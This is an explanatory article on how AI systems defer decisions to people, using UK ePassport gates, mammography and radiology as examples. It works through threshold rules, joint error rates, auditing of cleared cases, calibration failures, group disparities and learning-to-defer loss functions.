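# Deferral from AI to humans in joint decision-making

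## How a decision passes from an AI to a person

In deferral, an AI system assesses a case and then hands the final decision to a person. Border agencies use it to check passports, hospitals to read scans, and social media companies to find banned posts. In some versions the person sees the AI's answer and decides every case, while in others the person sees only the cases the AI passes on. Either way, the hope is that the software will settle the routine cases and a person will catch its mistakes on the rest.

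That hope can fail at several points between the first input and the final decision. Following a single case through the process shows where they are.

### One traveller at a passport gate

The ePassport gates at British airports are a convenient example because most of the steps are visible and a government inspector has examined the gates twice. Border Force, which checks people arriving in the United Kingdom, has run them since 2008. By 2023 it had 293 gates at 21 British ports, according to *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* by David Neal (2024), then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration.

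A traveller puts a passport on the reader and looks into a camera. Face-recognition software compares the live photograph with the picture stored in the passport's chip and produces a confidence score, a number for how likely the AI's answer is to be right. (In other systems, the score is how likely it is that a target, such as a tumour or a bomb, is present.) The threshold is the score at which a case changes route. If the score is above it, the software provisionally decides that the faces match. Unless something else is wrong, the gate then opens and the software closes the case. If the score is below the threshold, the gate stays shut and the traveller goes to a desk, where a referrals officer takes over.

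Thresholds used in practice can look oddly precise. Immigration Enforcement, another arm of the Home Office (the British interior ministry), requires a face-matching threshold above 0.64 for its live facial recognition. An outside report had detected no bias at 0.64.

The officer at the desk has more information than the gate, which had two photographs. The officer can question the traveller, observe their behaviour and use equipment for detecting impostors. The officer also knows that the gate did not open, but this is a weak clue because gates refer travellers for many reasons that have nothing to do with the face. The November 2026 version of the government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists many of these reasons, including a damaged chip, a missing digital travel permission, a child whose relationship to the accompanying adult needs checking, and a fault in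 the gate. Neal found that many referrals came from old applications to stay in the UK. Some of these travellers had since received permission, but the gates kept sending them to the desk because the Home Office's records were out of date. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, uses the term "operational rejection rate" for the share of travellers who end up in manual processing for any reason.

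The officer then makes the final decision, and somebody should record it, though this step is easy to neglect. Without a record, nobody can work out how often officers overturn the gate's provisional decision or whether the threshold is set sensibly. Neal (2022), in *An inspection of ePassport gates*, found that the manual logs of faults and incidents were poorly kept and inconsistent from port to port. The Home Office replied that a central system held all of this information accurately. It also counts "control breaches", in which a gate lets a passenger through in error, and its figures show few of them, but they can only include errors that somebody noticed. Two years after that inspection, Neal was still asking for data good enough to show trends in why the gates refer people.

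### Selective deferral and human sign-off

The passport gate is an example of selective deferral, in which the AI decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person. The gate can let people in, but it leaves every refusal to an officer. In content moderation, the AI often makes refusals itself. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) write that software usually catches the posts that obviously break the rules, while human moderators judge the ambiguous ones, where cultural context and common sense matter more.

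Under human sign-off, the AI gives a provisional decision on every case and a person must confirm or change each one. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who receives the software's verdict on whether a pictured skin lesion is melanoma, and accepts or rejects it. The dermatologist therefore sees every lesion. But the software saves labour only if checking its answer is quicker than working one out from scratch, and a quick check might miss the software's mistakes.

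In selective deferral, the designer's main choice is who decides. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies systems in which the human always decides, and the designer instead controls what information the person sees.

Neither form includes the arrangement in which a person judges first and the AI checks. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two orders in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. One group saw each X-ray and the AI's findings together, which amounts to human sign-off. The other group entered provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise them. In this second set-up, the AI gives a second opinion and does not defer. Deferral also excludes systems that merge the person's and the AI's answers by formula, such as a project mentioned by Nalisnick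 and colleagues that found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

Most laboratory evidence concerns something close to human sign-off. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which contained 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67 of those the participant saw the AI's answer at the outset, and in 28 the participant judged first. Only nine involved any delegation, and in several of those the human delegated to the AI. In more than half of the decision tasks, the participants had no relevant expertise. There is therefore little laboratory evidence on how trained officers handle the cases a selective system passes to them, so anyone studying this has to rely on field data.

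### Measuring what the AI passes on

Suppose 1,000 travellers walk up to the gates, 20 of them are impostors carrying somebody else's passport, and face matching is the only reason for a referral. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and 20 is surely far too many for a real airport.

| | Gate opens | Gate refers to an officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 2 | 18 | 20 |
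| Genuine travellers | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| All travellers | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the target is present, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system catches, here 18 of the 20 impostors, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The other 98 genuine travellers are false alarms, which are harmless cases that the system flags as targets (doctors call them false positives). The deferral rate is the share of all cases that the AI hands to a person, here 116 in 1,000, or 11.6%. Much of the technical literature instead reports the share of cases on which the model gives its own answer, here 88.4%, which *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) calls "coverage".

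Two features of this table also appear in almost every real system. First, no officer will question the two impostors in the first column. Second, the person at the desk can correct the 98 false alarms, and can also mistakenly let through some of the 18 impostors the software caught, but cannot affect a case the software has already closed. Under human sign-off the deferral rate is 100%, so the person could in principle catch those two impostors as well.

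A gate that is right 90% of the time on both impostors and genuine travellers still sends the officer more than five genuine travellers for every impostor. The ratio gets much worse when impostors are rarer. With two per 1,000 travellers and the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one referral in 56 would be an impostor. Researchers often cannot study rates this low because they would need enormous samples. In the X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used, about 7% of the possible findings were present (91 of 1,320), and the AI flagged any finding that scored 0.6 or higher. That prevalence is low for an experiment but would be very high for impostors at an airport.

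### Why organisations choose deferral

The plainest reason is to save staff. According to Neal's first inspection, the gates appeal because they let Border Force process large numbers of low-risk passengers faster and with fewer officers than at staffed desks. More than 260 million people had used them by July 2020. The operating rules limit the saving by requiring one officer to watch the monitoring screens and another to be ready for referrals whenever the gates are open. Staffing can still fall below this minimum, and in 2023 Neal's inspectors saw referrals desks at Heathrow stand empty for a significant period.

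Sometimes an organisation has to pass cases to a person. Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021) write in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* that ethical and legal considerations rule out full automation in security screening, which makes handing cases to a human essential. The law may require a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving the affected person somebody to appeal to.

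An ordinary machine-learning model returns an answer for every input, however strange. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways of letting a model withhold its answer where errors have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis and engineering. It distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case can be ambiguous because harmless and harmful examples look alike in the data, or because the model is too simple to tell them apart. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or because somebody has built the input to fool the model. More data does not always resolve ambiguity, because the deciding fact may be missing from the input. A doctor can order another test to look for that fact.

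### From Chow's reject option to the tired expert

The idea is much older than modern AI. C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) described a machine for reading characters that could reject a character instead of guessing. Its rule minimized errors for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the general relation between errors and rejections, and some later writers, including Hendrickx and colleagues, date the field from that paper. By the early 1990s the practice was routine in character recognition. When the US standards institute NIST scored more than 40 systems on tests for the Census, including one with 58,646 handwritten digits, most entrants supplied confidence values with their answers, and most of the others supplied a file marking which characters to reject.

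All this work stopped at the rejection. A clerk presumably then typed in the rejected character, but the mathematics represented the clerk only as a fixed penalty for each rejection. Verma and Nalisnick's *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) criticizes the older methods for ignoring the experts who will eventually decide the rejected cases.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took the second decision-maker into account with an approach they called learning to defer, which trains a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's. They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs in which the person's expected error is the same on every case. That assumption looks hard to defend, because people are better at some cases than others.

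Recent work models the person more realistically. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) observes that existing methods treat human performance as constant over time, which ignores fatigue during a shift. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the cases waiting for an expert as a queue. Because experts have limited capacity, whether it is worth handing over one more case depends partly on how many are already waiting.

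### What the division of labour assumes

Deferral is a good idea if three assumptions hold. The AI's score has to pick out the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. The person has to do better than the AI on those cases. And the person has to judge them independently, rather than simply follow the AI's first answer.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measures how well a score can find an AI's own errors. The model predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly and could leave its most uncertain predictions to a teacher. Deferring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, and the deferred predictions had an error rate 1.45 to 1.60 times that of the ones the model kept. The score was therefore informative, but these figures imply that the deferred fifth contained only 27 to 29% of all the mistakes. Scores surely sort errors far better on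 some other tasks, but this result shows that a statistically solid improvement can still leave most errors among the predictions no teacher would see.

Even if the score works and the hard cases reach a person, the person may be no better at them, because a case that is hard for the software can be hard for everyone. Madras and colleagues imagine a system that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor, who is even worse at them. It would be better for the software to answer despite its uncertainty. Steve Dann, as chief operating officer of Border Force, told passengers that the gates and manual checks are "two methods of conducting the same process". There would be little point in moving a doubtful face from one to the other if they were identical, but the officer can also ask questions.

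The best argument for involving a person is usually that they have information the system lacks. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, for example, may know things that no database holds. But this also makes it hard for software to work out when to consult the doctor. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system which routes cases well must be able to identify where the human is the better judge and where the model is. It cannot do this when the human relies on information it cannot observe. Selective deferral can still be useful, since a rough rule can be better than none, but the missing information limits how well any routing rule can do.

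Independence matters because a second judgement helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. A person can lose independence by copying the AI, but also in less obvious ways. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a physician who adds test results to an AI's recommendation without realising that it already takes them into account, and so counts the same evidence twice. This error is systematic, even though the physician is neither lazy nor credulous.

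In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This may be a reason to have people judge first, but these radiologists also rarely revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate overall.

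## Setting thresholds and combining the errors of two stages

A designer setting a threshold has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with using a person's time. Chow's rule, from his work on the trade-off between errors and rejections, turns that comparison into a numerical threshold.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a deferral carries a loss of c. If the AI's most likely answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer carries an average loss of 1 − p, so the AI should defer whenever p is below 1 − c. If the loss from an officer's check is a twentieth of the loss from an error, c is 0.05, and the AI should answer only when p is at least 0.95.

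When a case can only be harmless or a target, the rule defers cases whose probability of being a target falls in a middle band. With c at 0.2, the AI clears a case if that probability is below 0.2, flags it if it is above 0.8, and defers everything in between. At c = 0.5 the band disappears, because the more likely of two answers always has at least an even chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the AI doesn't need to know the exact probability. With c at 0.2, for example, it flags a case whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

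Chow used a single threshold because he treated all errors as equally bad. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends his rule to errors of unequal severity. Airports and hospitals need this extension because, for example, missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a deferral. Clearing a case with target probability p then has an expected loss of 100p, so the AI should clear a case only if p is below 0.002. Flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the upper threshold stays at 0.8. The AI now has to distinguish a one-in-400 chance from a one-in-600 chance, and checking that it can would take a very large amount of data.

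So far we have assumed that deferring carries a fixed penalty c for the person's time and that the person never makes mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add the person's chance of error to this penalty. If the person is wrong with probability e, the AI should defer only when p is below 1 − c − e. With c at 0.05 and e at 0.10, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85. If c is 0, whoever is more likely to be right should decide.

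Both costs can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate deferral cost for each input, and e can vary in the same way. If officers misjudge 40% of blurred photographs, the threshold for a blurred photograph should be 0.55, even though blur is what makes the software uncertain. Most organisations know at best an average error rate for their staff. Estimating e for each case requires records of people's past decisions, which systems trained on human decisions use.

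### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, the AI clears cases with low scores and defers all others. Radiologists call this "rule-out". The US National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes the same layout for checked baggage. Bags that the scanner's software clears go to the aircraft, and security officers look at images of most of the rest. This layout has one threshold, and every final error the AI makes by itself is a miss.

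Alternatively, the AI can decide the cases with the lowest and highest scores and defer the rest, as Chow's rule recommends when both kinds of automatic decision are acceptable. In breast screening, for example, software could dismiss the women with the lowest scores, recall those with the highest scores for further tests, and leave the others to a radiologist. The AI's final errors can then include both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

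In the third layout, human sign-off, the AI labels every case and defers it to a human, so the threshold only changes the label.

### When people see only flagged cases

In the first layout, the AI must flag a target and the person must then confirm it before anybody acts on it. So the joint sensitivity is the AI's sensitivity multiplied by the person's sensitivity on flagged cases. False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, because a harmless case causes a final false alarm only if the AI flags it and the person confirms it.

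Suppose 10,000 cases include 50 targets. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The person catches 90% of the targets the AI flags and clears 95% of the harmless cases it flags. These figures are invented. Fractional counts in the table are averages over many such batches.

| | Targets | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| AI flags, person clears | 4.5 | 945.25 | 949.75 |
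| AI flags, person confirms | 40.5 | 49.75 | 90.25 |
| All cases | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The AI defers 1,040 cases, or 10.4% of the total. Joint sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The joint false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, so joint specificity is 99.5%. Only 4% of the cases that reach the person are real targets, compared with 45% of the cases the person confirms.

That result is very good for false alarms but rather poor for misses, because two stages that each catch 90% of targets together catch fewer than either would alone. Even with a perfect person, joint sensitivity would be only 90%, because the person can only clear alarms and never sees the five targets in the first row.

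The remedy is to lower the AI's threshold so that it clears fewer cases. Suppose this raises the AI's sensitivity to 98% and cuts its specificity to 60%. If the person performs as before, the pair catches 44 targets instead of 40 or 41. But the AI now defers 4,029 cases instead of 1,040, and the pair raises 199 false alarms instead of 50. A later section discusses whether the person would perform as before with four times the caseload.

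We can start from the same figures for the other layouts. Suppose the AI is allowed to confirm its highest-scoring cases without a person, and these include 20 targets and five harmless cases in total. For sign-off, suppose the person also catches 60% of the targets that the AI labels harmless, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless cases that the AI labels correctly.

| Layout | Cases the person sees | Targets caught | False alarms |
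|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears low scores | 1,040 | 40.5 | 50 |
| AI decides both extremes | 1,015 | 42.5 | 55 |
| AI labels everything | 10,000 | 43.5 | 139 |

Letting the AI decide both extremes helps here because the person would have wrongly cleared two of the 20 obvious targets. This estimate of the benefit is probably too high, since a person who no longer sees the easiest targets would surely catch less than 90% of the others. Sign-off catches the most targets, but it takes nearly ten times as many readings as the first layout to catch only three more. That gain depends on the assumed 60% and would disappear if people just accepted the label "harmless".

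### Auditing the cases the AI clears

The five targets in the first row do not appear in the organisation's records. Even if later checks found every flagged target that the person had wrongly cleared, the records would show 40.5 catches out of 45, an apparent joint sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 81%. Medical statisticians know this problem well. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* covers screening in which negative results are not verified, because giving a definitive test to apparently healthy people is often costly, unacceptable or unethical. Its statistical model has to use assumptions in place of the missing results.

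The organisation can estimate how many targets the AI misses by auditing a random sample of the cases the AI cleared. It checks whether each sampled case contains a target, ideally with a more reliable method than a second look at the same image. If an audit of a tenth of the cleared cases finds ten targets, the AI has missed roughly 100.

Misses are hard to find by auditing because they are rare. In the example, only five of the 8,960 cleared cases are targets, so an audit of 500 cleared cases would find none of them about three-quarters of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors would have to check about 4,050 cases, which would use up nearly half of the saving. A small audit therefore has to run for a long time before finding no misses is good evidence that there are few. Checking only cases just below the threshold would take less work, but it would overlook targets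 to which the AI gave very low scores.

Hospitals have an advantage because missed cancers are usually found later. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 mammograms from one institution, all with at least a year of follow-up. Doctors confirmed a cancer within that year in 864 cases. The researchers scored the mammograms with the open-source model Mirai and simulated which ones it would have cleared at different thresholds.

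| Mirai threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

Even the lowest of these thresholds clears some cancers. The last column is the fairest measure of the harm, because radiologists missed the other cancers even when they read every mammogram.

The 0.20 threshold maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common statistical convention. Because harmless mammograms outnumbered cancers by about 131 to one, this treats one missed cancer as equal to about 131 harmless mammograms sent for reading. Probably nobody would have chosen that ratio deliberately. Under Chow's approach, the designer at least has to state the ratio explicitly.

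Bernstein and colleagues also look for a threshold that causes no net increase in missed cancers. They get 0.05 by assuming that radiologists with fewer cases to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those cases. That would offset the 30 cancers missed among the cleared cases. They acknowledge that the 30% is hypothetical, but the safety of the threshold depends on it.

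### Errors that the AI and the person share

Joint sensitivity is exactly the product of the AI's sensitivity and the person's sensitivity on the cases the AI flags. Organisations often have the person's sensitivity on all cases instead. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* multiplies sensitivities measured on all cases, under the common assumption that tests err independently given the patient's true condition. If the tests tend to be right and wrong on the same patients, the product needs a correction. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, adds a covariance term to correct it.

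The mammograms in the study by Bernstein and colleagues show how large the correction can be. Radiologists had caught 83% of all the cancers, but at a threshold of 0.20, they had caught 90% of the cancers Mirai would pass on and only 63% of those it would clear. Assuming independence gives a joint sensitivity of 61%, while the actual figure is 67%. The false alarms of the two stages also overlapped, so the joint false-alarm rate is 3% rather than the 2% predicted under independence.

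When the AI clears some cases by itself and leaves the rest to the radiologist, shared errors help when cancer is present, contrary to the usual advice that a second judgement should be independent of the first. If the AI clears a cancer, the patient is worse off only if the radiologist would have caught it. Shared errors do damage in harmless cases, because a radiologist misled by the same shadows cannot clear the AI's false alarms. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, proved both effects for a broad class of statistical models, and proved that both reverse when the AI flags cases by itself and leaves the rest to the radiologist. There, a second reader is useful for catching cancers that the AI overlooks, so different errors are an advantage.

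Their test on mammograms from Emory University is consistent with this. Radiologists alone caught 76% of cancers in a small test set. An AI clearing cases at 72% sensitivity would have reduced this to 62% but raised specificity from 77% to 93%. If the AI's and radiologists' errors had been independent, sensitivity would have fallen to 55%.

### Where thresholds fail

Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is correct, and an AI's confidence score may not match that probability. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only seven in ten are correct, a threshold of 0.9 lets through three times as many errors among answers with that score as the designer intended.

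Engineers can often fix this by rescaling the scores against known cases. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that rescaling does little to help an AI pick out its own errors, because it rarely changes the order of the cases. If a hospital has enough staff to check the 20% of cases the AI is least certain about, it will usually check the same 20% before and after rescaling. With perfect ordering, an AI that is right 80% of the time could keep 80% of the cases and make no errors on them. Real systems fall short of this because some cases are unpredictable, the model may be too simple, the ordering is imperfect, samples are finite, and the data change after training. Better ordering requires a better score, such as one that combines several models.

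Confident errors are worse than badly scaled scores because no threshold removes them. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight fairly small open-weight models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On 1,206 image slices from patients treated for brain tumours, they tried every possible threshold for every model. No threshold left a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. With an error rate of up to 10% allowed, one model could answer for 24% of the slices, and no other model could answer for more than 2.5%. One medical model stated a confidence of 0.95 while missing more than half of the lesions.

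This is because stated confidence mostly depended on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B, the best of the eight models at a 10% error rate, had an average confidence of 0.97 when it reported an abnormality, whether or not there was one, and about 0.91 when it reported none. At a 20% error rate, accepting all its "yes" answers regardless of confidence kept more slices than any confidence threshold did. The reference labels came from outlines of annotated tissue, so some "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But four of the models still failed the 5% test when the researchers included only large lesions and slices well away from any annotation. These results provide little evidence about scores from a model's internal probabilities, which other studies have found more useful.

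A threshold can also stop working when the population changes. About 70% of those slices contained a lesion, and 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculate that if only 10% had contained one, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. If a hospital tested the system in a tumour clinic and then moved it to routine scans, where lesions are rarer, a larger share of its "yes" answers would be wrong at the same threshold.

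New equipment can harm performance even more. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained models to find glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in a set of 101,442 photographs of the retina. On photographs from a camera that had not supplied any of the training images, all the models classified so badly that testing deferral became pointless. Thresholds were hard to set even on familiar images, because uncertainty scores bunched near zero and a tiny change in the threshold could make a model defer everything. With Monte Carlo dropout, a common method of estimating uncertainty, deferring more cases lowered accuracy on the cases the model kept, though with several other methods it raised accuracy.

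### Judging the AI and the person together

Researchers have usually tested uncertainty measures by the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps. If the measure is any good, this error rate falls as the AI defers more, so the best policy appears to be deferring everything.

At the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues presented *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, which also counts the doctors' errors. It plots the total error rate at every deferral rate, from the AI deciding everything to doctors deciding everything. With a useful uncertainty measure, the curve dips below both endpoints, whereas a useless one gives a straight line between them.

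They tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the cases, giving about 14 opinions on each. Every joint system beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the joint systems scored about 4% higher than either on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. Beyond a certain share of cases, sending more to doctors made results worse. That share was higher at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, so a threshold chosen on old data might not suit new settings.

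The size of the benefit is less certain, because Konuk and colleagues reported each system at its best threshold, which they picked after seeing the results, and the main test set had only 278 patients. One method, temperature scaling, had unimpressive results on the standard measures but performed best in the joint test. That could be partly luck, since temperature scaling is a form of rescaling and should barely change the order of the cases.

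In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose a threshold on one set of cases and test it unchanged on another, to avoid picking it in hindsight. They measure the accuracy of the whole system as the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, weighted by the share it keeps, plus the reviewer's accuracy on the rest, weighted by the share the AI defers. The same formula gives the minimum reviewer accuracy needed to reach a target. If the AI keeps 70% of cases and gets 80% of those right, it contributes 56 percentage points to overall accuracy. For the system to reach 76%, the reviewer has to get at least two-thirds of the remaining cases right, and somewhat more to allow for sampling error.

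Their case study covered 16 AI agents answering questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed soon after a CT scan. Two agents had almost the same accuracy by themselves, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. The two would be about equal in an ordinary ranking, but Sonnet 5, though slightly less accurate, would need about a quarter less of the reviewers' time.

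That study assumed the reviewer's accuracy, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that it may fall when the AI passes on mostly hard cases. Simulations that reuse old human decisions also assume that people judge a case the same way after an AI has passed it on, which *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) calls the assumption of "consistent behavior". *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* increased the share of scans that an AI read alone in steps of 10% and compared the results with what radiologists had found in practice. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* set clearing thresholds for 99% and 97% sensitivity and kept the radiologists' original verdicts on every case that the software did not clear. The assumption is doubtful, because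 *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more when an AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without any AI.

### Gaps between groups

A threshold can raise average accuracy while making the AI's answers worse for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) compared groups in five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose in all five datasets. In a task about hair colour in photographs, however, accuracy fell for the group where it was already lowest. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% in the next lowest, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20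 percentage points.

Keeping only the AI's confident answers can lower its accuracy for a group when many of its errors are confident. For example, suppose the AI is right for 60 of the 100 people in a group, but is confident in 30 of its 40 errors and only 20 of its 60 correct answers. Its accuracy for this group then drops from 60% to 40% if it keeps only its confident answers. Something like this can happen with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be still undiagnosed.

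Jones and colleagues got much better results from models trained to be about equally accurate for every group. For these models, withholding uncertain answers helped each group. But the training requires data on who belongs to which group, which an organisation may not have. Their figures also cover only the cases that the AI answers, so a group could still do well overall if the AI deferred many of that group's cases to a good doctor.

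Being deferred more often is itself a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses loan applicants from groups with sparse or patchy credit histories. Even if a lender applies the same uncertainty threshold to everyone, it may send these applicants to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend on a particular loan officer's judgement. The problem is worse when scores that are well calibrated for the whole population are badly calibrated within one group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups most, and proposes withholding a prediction only when the data rule out every fixed answer.

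The effect isn't universal. In the student predictions examined by *Knowing When to Defer*, when the overall deferral rate was 20%, the rate for every gender category was between 19% and 22%. It varied more with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, which may be because older students' outcomes were harder to predict. Separate thresholds could even out these rates, but that would do little for the patients with fluid and no chest tube, because the AI can be confidently wrong about them. To find those errors, a hospital would have to audit the cases its AI clears and count the misses separately for each group.

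## Learning from past human decisions when to defer

An AI that is unsure of a case should pass it to a person only if the person is likely to do better, but a threshold on the AI's confidence score doesn't account for the person's accuracy. Suppose a radiologist has a 75% chance of reading each of two scans correctly. The AI has an 80% chance of being right about the first scan and a 60% chance of being right about the second, and its confidence scores match these chances. If the hospital defers every scan with a confidence score below 85%, the radiologist gets both, even though the AI is more likely to read the first one correctly.

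| Policy | Chance of a correct answer, first scan | Second scan | Average | Scans the radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides both | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Defer below 85% confidence | 75% | 75% | 75% | 2 |
| Defer only the second scan | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 1 |

Deferring the first scan makes a correct answer less likely and takes up the radiologist's time. A threshold can also cause the opposite mistake. If the AI were 90% sure of a third scan that the radiologist would get right 98% of the time, the hospital should defer it, but under the 85% threshold the AI would keep it.

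Lowering the threshold to 75% would be enough for the two scans in the table, because the radiologist is equally accurate on both. When the radiologist's accuracy varies from scan to scan, the system needs to estimate it for each one. Software can learn to do this from records of what radiologists decided and what turned out to be true, much as it learns to recognise a tumour.

### The classifier, the rejector and their joint loss

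Madras and colleagues trained a model with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of passing the case on to a person. They trained it to minimise the loss of the whole system, which is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the person's loss on the cases it passes on. Only the model can change during training, so it has to adapt to the person's strengths and weaknesses. These include bias as well as accuracy, so if a judge treats one group unfairly, a fairer model should keep more of that group's cases. Real records of such decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated three decision-makers: one who was accurate and had extra information, one who was heavily biased, and one who was erratic with some groups.

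*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied the detection of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. For each photograph of a retina, it predicted the doctors' error and the algorithm's error separately, then gave the algorithm the photographs where the doctors' predicted error exceeded its own by the most. Although the algorithm was better on average, with an error rate of 4% against the doctors' 5.5% or so, dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them look at each remaining photograph, so a hospital could not get the full improvement and also save all that time.

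Mozannar and Sontag put the problem in the form that most later work uses. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) to each case x. A rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 0 if the system keeps the case and r(x) = 1 if it defers. If y is the true answer and m is the person's answer, the joint loss is the average over all cases of

[h(x) ≠ y] · [r(x) = 0] + [m ≠ y] · [r(x) = 1]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first product counts the classifier's errors only on the cases the system keeps, and the second counts the person's errors only on the cases the system defers.

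To make the fewest errors, the system should defer on a case x when the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the system keeps the case, it should give the most likely answer, and its chance of error is 1 minus the probability of that answer. If it defers, the chance of error is 1 minus the probability that the person is right about a case like x. When the two chances are equal, deferring doesn't affect accuracy, though a hospital that values its doctors' time would keep the case. The system needs to estimate how likely the person is to be right, but it doesn't have to predict which answer the person would give.

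### The surrogate loss, term by term

The joint loss is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no decision, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For a scan that either shows a tumour or does not, the network has three outputs, "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer", and it converts them into positive shares q that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. For each training case, the surrogate loss is

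−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer)

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the true answer's share is one and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. It applies to every case, whether or not the person was right.

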